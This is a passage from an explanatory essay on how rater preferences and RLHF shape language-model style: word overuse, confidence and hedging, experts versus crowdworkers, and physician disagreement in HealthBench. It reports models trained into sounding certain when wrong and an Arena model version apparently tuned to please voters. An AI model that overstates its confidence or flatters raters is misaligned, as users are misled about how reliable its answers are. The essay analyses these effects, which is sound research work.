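A rare trait can have a low strength even when raters feel strongly about it. Refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05 here, yet Movva and colleagues found that refusals lowered the win rate on LMArena by 31 points. With evenly balanced answers, a 31-point drop corresponds to a kappa of −0.31, and the two answers differed in refusal in about 16% of their pairs. Multiplying −0.31 by 16% gives about −0.05, so the two results are consistent. Strength is therefore more useful for predicting a trait's effect on a whole dataset than for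 describing how much raters care about it.

Answers with many headings and lists tend to be long, and Findeis and colleagues don't control for length, so their measures of formatting and verbosity partly capture the same thing. Movva and colleagues held length constant, so their 19-point effect is better evidence that voters like formatting itself. Both teams found that PRISM's raters favored a less casual tone than Arena's voters did. Because both analyzed the same two sources, their agreement supports their methods but adds no new evidence about why the groups differed.

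Findeis and colleagues also used the toolkit to compare models. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick but entered a different, experimental version in Chatbot Arena. Given the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose than the public one in almost every pair of responses. The strength of the difference was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for enthusiasm. We might expect this if Meta had tuned the Arena version to please voters, and training had amplified their mild preference for longer responses until the model was almost always verbose. But the comparison covers only the finished models, not how Meta trained them.

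### Favored words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for preferences for individual words. They compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with the Instruct version, which has had post-training. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chat assistants were common, and produced more than two million words. The table shows how often some words appeared per million.

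| Word | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is over 8,000%, but that percentage is very imprecise because the base version used the word only once or twice. "Radar" is probably on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the Instruct version stayed on topic better. But overall, the list seems to reflect a real habit. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts.

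Juzek and Ward think training on people's preferences is the most plausible cause. The two versions also differ in other ways, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but Juzek and Ward say this is not known to cause overuse of words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests that it might. It compared 105 models' answers to 96 prompts that called for a single word, then tested a few open models after each stage of training. For one of these, OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance between its answers and those of the 105 models fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. Single-word answers are very different from medical abstracts, but models may pick up much of their shared vocabulary from example answers, before they are trained on raters' choices.

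#### Do raters choose these words?

For a more direct test, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions that were too long or too short, along with any that contained "delve" or 20 other words known for their overuse by AI. Each remaining version got a score, found by adding up, for all its words,

(percentage increase from the base to the Instruct version) / 1,000

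One use of "underscore" added about 2.8 points, while a word that had only doubled in frequency added 0.1. The researchers then chose 30 abstracts with a large gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, though both had almost the same number of words.

One study recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. Many failed attention checks or answered too quickly to have read the texts, which left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

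The 52.4% result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so another 30 pairs might well have shown no preference. Juzek and Ward's regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gave 52.4%, and its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. The regression's significance test compares 52.4% with zero, not with 50%. A test that treats every rating as independent does find a significant difference from 50% (p < 0.01), but each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in total, so one unusual pair could affect many ratings.

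"Nuanced" also complicates the theory that models overuse words because raters like them. It had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they noticed the pattern only afterward and say it needs more data. Even if the overall preference is real, they didn't train a model on these choices, so whether it would be enough to produce the overuse can only be estimated by calculation.

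### Did "delve" come from African raters?

ChatGPT became known for overusing "delve". One popular theory, which the journalist Alex Hern set out in 2024, is that the habit came from its raters. AI companies hired many raters in Africa, and Nigerians supposedly use the word more than Americans do. The evidence so far doesn't support this theory, but it is too limited to rule it out.

The 52.4% result is inconclusive because Juzek and Ward removed every text containing "delve" and had no comparison group from elsewhere. Four hundred Americans rating the same pairs might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward say they can't separate the effects of age, region and dialect from those of the task. People who skim unfamiliar abstracts may treat an academic-sounding word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

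It isn't clear that "delve" is especially common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused and that had surged in medical abstracts. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many countries, and found no variety in which they were especially common. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian writing as in a US collection. But the Nigerian figure comes from five two-word phrases containing "delve", in a collection of about 400,000 words. Each use normally appears in two such phrases, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so there may have been only about three uses.

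Raters don't necessarily like the word "delve". In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to compare abstracts with and without overused words. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, people chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the other pairs. By then, some of them may have associated "delve" with ChatGPT, so we can't infer from their reaction how raters felt before the word became notorious. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include the overused words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

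Chooi came closest to testing whether the raters' country affects a model. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta probably used Scale AI, so Nigerians may have helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. For the base and post-trained versions of each model, Chooi calculated

D = distance from US English − distance from Nigerian English

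using the frequencies of two-word phrases. The distance is 0 if two collections have identical frequencies and 1 if they share no phrases, so D rises as a model's text moves toward Nigerian English. The two base models had similar values. Post-training raised D for Llama 2 and lowered it slightly for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 also came to favor phrases such as "it is" over "it's", and Chooi links this to the preference for formal English in Nigerian schools.

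This suggests an imprint on style, but there are other explanations. Meta changed much else about post-training between the two models, including the example answers. The Nigerian collection was all written text, while the US one seems to have contained more conversation or storytelling, since phrases such as "do you" and "i was" were more typical of it. A model that became more formal for any reason could therefore have seemed more Nigerian. Chooi recommends training identical models with raters from different English-speaking countries, which would avoid most of these problems.

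Chooi's counts of "delve" itself are slight evidence against the theory. The post-trained Llama 2 produced 7 phrases containing the word, out of about 224,000. The post-trained Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, produced 12 out of about 244,000. The increase relative to the base model was larger for Llama 2, but the base versions had produced only one such phrase for Llama 2 and two for Llama 3.1. Chooi concludes that the numbers are too small to decide the question.

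A model can also acquire a favorite word that no group of people is known to favor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it also grew in answers produced without that prompt, at nearly the same relative rate.

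OpenAI also found many mentions of these creatures in the example answers it used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. Reusing a model's answers can strengthen a habit without further encouragement from raters. OpenAI could trace the goblins to their source because it had records of the rewards and the training data. Someone who could see only ChatGPT's answers might have blamed the raters' vocabulary.

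## Do raters teach models to sound more certain?

A confident answer may win a comparison because it is better, or because its tone makes raters less likely to notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the second possibility in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five chat models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. One instruction called for "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answers, another for authoritative, persuasive ones, and two others for simple or complex language.

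Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
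| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about eleven errors in the assertive answers for every one the crowdworkers flagged, compared with fewer than two in the cautious answers. Complexity had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so 12.5% is about six errors and 24.6% is about 14. They also knew what they were testing and could probably guess each answer's instruction from its tone. So it's unclear whether the assertive answers really contained more errors, but the crowdworkers clearly missed a lot of errors.

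Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the assertiveness ratings. This correlation may overstate how much raters prefer confidence, because the assertiveness ratings measured how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so some low scores may reflect annoyance at not getting an answer.

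Hosking and colleagues compared existing models and did not train one. They found that Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality, which they call preliminary evidence about RLHF. But the models came from different companies and differed in size, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though with a different method. Llama 2 also wasn't always confident. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and advised against trying.

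### Do raters like certainty or dislike doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", or doubt, such as "I think it's". Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so raters showed no preference for them. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with phrases of doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with phrases of certainty.

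These preferences are slight. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the figures imply that about 52.9% of texts expressing doubt were rejected, compared with about 52.0% of texts expressing certainty. The counts don't account for whether a text was correct or how long it was.

A reward model trained on these datasets had much stronger preferences. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with plain, certain and doubtful responses (a doubtful one might begin "I think it's"). Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful responses means the plain one should win more than 99% of the time. As with length and jargon, the reward model seems to have exaggerated the raters' preferences. But most of its training data looked nothing like these short responses.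 Doubtful responses may also deserve a lower score here, because a model should usually be able to name a capital city.

A model can sound certain without saying "I'm certain." In another experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI's answers, then chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those whose openings expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes "I think" can therefore make a model sound more certain, even if raters dislike explicit claims of certainty.

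Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find where in training the change happens. Most of their prompts asked for some expression of confidence. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than doubt. Llama 2's chat version also expressed certainty more often than its base version did, but it had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

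This is fairly good evidence that RLHF contributed, although OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. It also fits the reward model's scores. If a prompt requires the model to express some level of confidence, it loses less reward by expressing certainty than by expressing doubt.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that preference data rewards confidence as well as penalizing restraint. It presents no new data, and Zhou and colleagues' counts support only the claim about restraint.

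### Confidence before and after preference training

A model's confidence can also mean the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) measured this after each stage of training for Tülu 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. Each version answered 22,267 factual questions in about three tokens each. The researchers counted an answer as highly confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

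| Stage | Highly confident and right | Highly confident and wrong | Share of highly confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The model gave highly confident answers far more often, and a growing share of them were wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some of these errors, because a three-token answer that just meets the threshold has a total probability of about 0.86 and should be wrong about 14% of the time. The increase between stages is therefore more informative than the final 13%.

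Preferences can explain only part of the increase. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the confident errors before DPO began, and the last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, added another 37%. The preferences don't have to come from people either. Confident errors also rose from the base model to the DPO version of Zephyr, another model in the study, whose preference data, *UltraFeedback*, was scored by GPT-4. But Zephyr's answers also became much longer, which makes its stages harder to compare.

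The exact multiples are unreliable because different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base Llama model on the same number of questions. But all three are far below the 852 after Tülu 3's final stage.

Token probabilities don't measure whether a model hedges in words. A model can give the words "I'm not sure" a probability of nearly 1, or state a fact plainly after giving it a probability of only 0.3. Training could make a model's probabilities more extreme without changing how often it says "I think".

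#### The same preferences with a different training rule

Some of the overconfidence may come from how DPO uses choices. Let m be the difference between the rewards that DPO implicitly assigns to the chosen and rejected answers. The loss for the pair is

−ln σ(m)

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this loss is −σ(−m), which is −0.5 when m is 0 and about −0.02 when m is 3.8. It never reaches zero, so each pass through the data pushes the two answers further apart, even if the model has no idea which is true.

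When the data includes only one rater's choice per pair, every preference looks unanimous, so recording more raters' choices would help. If 70% of raters preferred one answer and the data included all their choices, the loss would be lowest at m = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training would not push m any higher.

Huang and colleagues tested a different remedy, a limit on m that is lower when the original model is unsure. They trained a Mistral model on 3,000 pairs from *UltraFeedback*, with and without the limit.

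| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with the limit | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |

Both runs used the same preferences, so the training rule alone accounts for the gap after eight passes. After one pass, the limit made little difference. A model's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked confidence, especially if developers trained it on the same pairs many times.

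#### Why the reason for a low score may not matter

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze mathematically how training can amplify a bias in raters' choices. They study models that agree with users too readily, but their reasoning also applies to hedging. Whether a trait becomes more common at the start of training depends on its covariance with reward across the starting model's answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance is

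q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where q is the share of answers with the trait. If the model hedges in 30% of its answers to a question and those answers score 0.5 points lower on average, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.105, and hedging becomes less common.

Like the Bradley-Terry formula, this one leaves out the raters' reasons. If they rejected hedged answers only because most were vague, the model could also stop giving useful warnings, unless it learned to distinguish them from vague hedges.

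### Three kinds of hedging

Researchers often use "hedging" or "uncertainty" for three different things. The first is doubt about a fact, as in "Probably four days, but I'm not sure." This helps the user if the model is often wrong about such facts. The second is neutrality on a contested question, as in setting out the arguments about abortion without taking a side. This need not involve doubt about any fact. The third is evasion, as in "Food safety is complicated, so please consult a professional", which leaves the user without an answer.

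Confusing these makes the results from preference datasets look contradictory. The table shows some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found with length held constant.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
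| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Discusses religion neutrally and stays on topic | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

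PRISM's raters disliked both strong opinions and a refusal to give any, perhaps because they wanted the model to discuss the subject without pushing them toward a side. Findeis and colleagues found that the same raters favored confident statements. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want a model to state facts firmly but be restrained in its opinions.

Evasive answers do badly wherever they appear in the table, but neutral answers can do well if they have substance. Community Alignment's raters hardly minded answers that depended on the person's circumstances. They might not have minded the rice answer's "It depends on several things" either, though many of their questions were about personal choices, where such an opening is more natural.

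The table is much less informative about doubt. The traits from Anthropic's data and PRISM that mention uncertainty combine it with a failure to answer. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show whether raters punish a model for admitting justified doubt about a fact. They warn that a model trained on Anthropic's data might learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of to be helpful.

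The short descriptions of traits can also be misleading. In PRISM, avoiding personal opinions in a "neutral, informational tone" lowered the win rate by 8 points, but avoiding first-person opinions in a "neutral, impersonal tone" raised it by 5. Either the features differ in ways the descriptions don't capture, or the smaller effect is due to chance.

Findeis and colleagues measured some of these traits separately in Chatbot Arena. Confident statements had a strength of 0.10, an avoidant tone −0.07, and admitting limitations or uncertainty −0.05. The last trait still combines two behaviors, because "As an AI, I can't taste food" admits a limitation without expressing doubt about any fact.

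The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick was far more verbose than the public version but admitted limitations or uncertainty only slightly less, with a strength of −0.03. However, the public version may have admitted them so rarely that there was little room for a decrease.

### When are raters right to reject a hedge?

Raters can have good reason to penalize hedging, even if they care only about accuracy. Huang and colleagues told a Llama 3 model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed 5.6% of its confident errors, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

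Whether doubt is useful depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a reader takes a plain statement as certain and "I'm not sure" as a 50% chance. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the model is right a share a of the time, the average penalty for plain statements is

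a × 0² + (1 − a) × 1² = 1 − a

It is always 0.25 for doubtful statements, so doubt is better only when the model is right less than 75% of the time.

Raters usually don't know that share. They may not even know whether the answer they are rating is correct, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers showed. They could reject justified doubt simply because they can't tell it is justified, even if they have no fixed preference for confidence.

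People can learn to value an AI's expressions of doubt when they find out whether its answers were right. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. The AI sounded sure only when it was right, and participants learned after each question whether it had been. After about 20 rounds, they relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on doubtful ones about 1% of the time. Raters who make a single choice and never learn which answer was right don't get this practice.

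An experiment could separate a taste for confidence from a reasonable dislike of empty qualifications:

1. Choose some factual questions that a model gets right 95% of the time and others that it gets right 50% of the time.
2. Write three versions of each answer, with the same claim and about the same length. One is plain, one expresses doubt about the claim, and one adds an empty qualification such as "there are many factors to consider".
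3. Have two groups of raters choose between the versions, and tell only one group how often the model is right on each kind of question.
4. Train copies of the same model on each group's choices, with several runs per group.

Raters who prefer confidence would choose the plain version even when they knew the model was wrong half the time. Raters who dislike only empty qualifications would reject those on every question but choose the doubtful version for the harder ones. If only the uninformed raters rejected justified doubt, the problem would be missing information, which domain experts might be able to supply themselves.

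Testing the trained models would show whether this matters to users. A model that expressed less doubt only when it was right would have become more useful, but one that did so whether it was right or wrong would sound more certain without being more reliable.

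## Do experts and lay raters want different things?

Experts can sometimes tell whether the uncertainty expressed in an answer is justified, which is one reason developers pay more for them. A physician rating an answer about antibiotics may notice a wrong dose that a crowdworker would miss.

A physician may choose differently from a lay rater because of medical knowledge, a taste for short answers, or a professional convention such as listing side effects whenever a drug comes up. A developer who hires physicians for their knowledge also gets their tastes and conventions, which are more likely than the knowledge to affect the model's character. If raters only choose between two answers, their choices don't show which of the three was the reason.

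### The same answers, judged by both groups

Experts and ordinary crowdworkers can be compared directly in MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, because both groups judged the same 10,461 pairs of answers. Two people from each group judged every pair. Both groups came through Prolific, and the experts had a graduate degree in a field relevant to the prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raters also said whether their preference was slight or clear, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons for their choices.

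Findeis and colleagues used their strength score to measure which traits each group favored. The score is positive when raters tend to choose the answer with more of a trait. They also scored GPT-4-Turbo's choices. Each human group has two scores per trait because the researchers split its judgments into two sets, each covering every pair of answers once.

| Trait of the answer | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
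|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts and crowdworkers both liked long, formatted, formal answers, but the experts liked them slightly less. The five traits covering length, formatting and formality were also the ones, out of 40, on which the two groups and GPT-4-Turbo differed most. If every pair had contained a longer answer and nobody had called a tie, the experts would have chosen the longer one about 65.5% of the time and the crowdworkers about 68.5%. The gap is small but probably real, since the two sets of judgments within each group differed much less.

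Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may follow simpler rules of thumb. The experts' scores were between 84% and 94% of the crowdworkers' on all five traits. This would happen if experts had the same tastes but decided some pairs on other grounds, such as an error in the longer answer. It would also happen if experts called more ties or chose at random more often.

If the experts had caught many more errors, they should also have favored factually correct answers more strongly. Correctness isn't among the five traits in the table, so the gap on it was at most about 0.06. A gap that size could still be meaningful, because correctness had a strength of only 0.11 in Chatbot Arena. The correctness labels also came from Gemini, which may have missed errors the experts noticed. The raters' separate judgments of truthfulness would be better evidence of their knowledge.

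None of these studies trained one model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers'. The earlier calculation for two equally likely styles gives a rough idea of what would happen, with the same caveats. With β at 0.1, the experts' 65.5% preference for longer answers would produce a model that wrote the longer answer 99.8% of the time, and the crowdworkers' 68.5% would raise that to over 99.9%. When two groups lean the same way, training can amplify their preferences so much that the models differ less than the groups do. Hiring experts like these would probably do little to make a model concise.

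### Disagreements about particular pairs

Groups with similar average tastes can still disagree about many individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowdworker verdicts on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these pairs, mostly because one group called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, or about 265 pairs.

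Across the whole dataset, the share of pairs where the two groups chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha handled split votes. The low figure appears to be the same 265 or so pairs divided by all 10,461. The high figure depends on treating answer A as a group's winner whenever its two members disagreed. Neither is a better estimate than 9.2%, which covers only the pairs where both members of each group agreed.

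Some opposite verdicts would occur even if expertise made no difference, because individuals disagree. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. If two of the four raters choose answer A and two choose answer B, there are six ways to pick the two who chose A, and two of those put the experts on one side and the crowdworkers on the other. So a third of even splits would look like a dispute between the groups by chance alone. Jha doesn't report how many even splits there were, so we can't tell how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

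Results from MT-Bench give another reason for doubt. The researchers who created the benchmark and the experts they recruited judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. So two groups with some claim to expertise contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both compared their researchers with their paid raters. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported only about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If chance agreement was 50%, the kappa between researchers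 and raters was 0.54 at OpenAI and 0.26 at Anthropic.

OpenAI trained and supervised its raters more closely than Anthropic did. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI's raters compared summaries and Anthropic's compared replies in open-ended conversations. The difference in agreement with researchers therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had hired more knowledgeable people. High agreement may mostly show that raters have learned what the researchers want.

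#### What happens when the disagreements are averaged

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often their answers won. The experts' and crowdworkers' judgments produced the same ranking, although individual models' win rates differed by up to 2.8 percentage points. Jha estimates that changing the judges would alter the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, because the models' win rates would be closer together.

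Jha suspects that the choice of raters matters more for reward models, which train on individual verdicts. This seems only partly right. A reward model learns patterns across many verdicts, so disagreements unrelated to any trait of the answers would mostly weaken its preferences. Disagreements that followed a pattern, such as experts consistently rejecting answers that oversimplify, could change which answers it prefers.

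Jha tested three open models as raters, two from the Qwen family and one from Google. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who replaces human raters with a model may therefore get judgments closer to a crowdworker's than an expert's. GPT-4-Turbo's scores in the earlier table also suggest this, since the model favored length and formatting even more than the crowdworkers did.

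These models may have leaned toward the crowdworkers because they had been trained on crowdworkers' preferences. Jha suggests this but couldn't test it without knowing what data the models had trained on. The models were also unreliable raters. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs, and the least consistent model leaned furthest toward the crowdworkers.

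### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset rated by about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, and found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

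They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
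| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause, even though MultiPref's raters liked long answers on average. A large minority may still prefer short answers, or some people may want detail only for some questions.

Errors contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref, which suggests that raters' knowledge mattered less than their tastes. But this figure could be too low, because the researchers identified the causes themselves and might have missed a mistake about tax law as easily as a crowdworker did. They would then have attributed the dispute to something visible, such as length. They also analyzed all of MultiPref's raters together, so their results don't show whether experts were more likely to disagree with crowdworkers or with other experts.

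#### How reward models handle a divided group

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every rater's choice. In both cases, the gap between the models' scores for the two answers was about as large when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. The researchers checked whether the size of this gap could identify disputed pairs, using a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect identification gets 1. On MultiPref, the result was 0.458 for the model trained on majority choices and 0.438 for the one trained on every choice.

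A standard reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that divide people. The researchers' alternative predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then follows a normal distribution with mean

μ(A) − μ(B)

and variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

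where ρ allows for raters judging similar answers similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a clear preference.

Suppose the short and long answers about rice have the same average reward and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28% will, while 14% will clearly prefer the short answer and another 14% the long one. An ordinary reward model would treat these two situations identically.

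On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615 at identifying disputed pairs. It predicted raters' choices correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on majority choices. The new model is still not very good at recognizing disputes, and the researchers didn't use it to train a chat model. In principle, a developer could use it to avoid teaching a chat model one group's taste when people are evenly divided.

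Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to score the winning answer further above the losing one when more of MultiPref's four raters agreed. The model did 3.0 percentage points better than a standard reward model on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer better answers. Because the method gives more weight to preferences that experts and crowdworkers share, it should reduce the influence of conventions that only experts follow, whether or not those conventions are good.

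### Physicians judging medical answers

Experts disagree with one another even in medicine, where it seems knowledge should matter more than taste. For HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians judge whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria, such as telling the user when to seek emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most cases had two judges, and the judges disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

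The physicians judged that a criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people approving 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). If we treat every case as having two judges, kappa is about 0.36. The physicians therefore agreed well above chance but were far from a consensus, even though they were applying written criteria rather than choosing the answer they preferred.

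Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. This makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for one of these physicians, but it doesn't show that the judgments of either are correct.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the judgments by source to find where the disagreement came from. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and consistent differences between physicians for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from how a particular physician responded to it.

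The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians approve an answer. A fairly strict physician might approve 69% of cases and a fairly lenient one 82%. This difference hardly matters when averaged over 186 people, but it could matter to a developer who hired only three physicians.

This number also measures only differences in how strict the physicians were. One physician might approve blunt answers and reject gentle ones, while another does the opposite. If both approved 77% of answers overall, the difference in their tastes would be counted in the unexplained 81.8%, so physicians could still have strong individual tastes.

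Some of the disagreement came from the questions. When a prompt was ambiguous or left out information the physicians needed, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when the prompt involved no uncertainty. The odds barely changed when the medical facts themselves were uncertain. This resembles the disputes over ambiguous prompts in MultiPref and suggests that clearer questions might increase agreement more than hiring better-qualified physicians would. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

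Of the seven groups of criteria, those about hedging had the least disagreement, at 19.2%, and those about asking for more context had the most, at 30.0%. Physicians may share a professional standard for when an answer should express doubt. But disagreement is also lower when nearly every answer passes, so these rates could be misleading without the pass rates.

The researchers found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged. HealthBench's data also can't be used to compare physicians with lay people, because no lay people judged the same answers. It would be useful to have crowdworkers apply the same criteria with and without a short explanation of the relevant medicine. If the explanation closed most of the gap with physicians, the gap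 was mostly due to medical knowledge.

### Professional writers and ordinary readers

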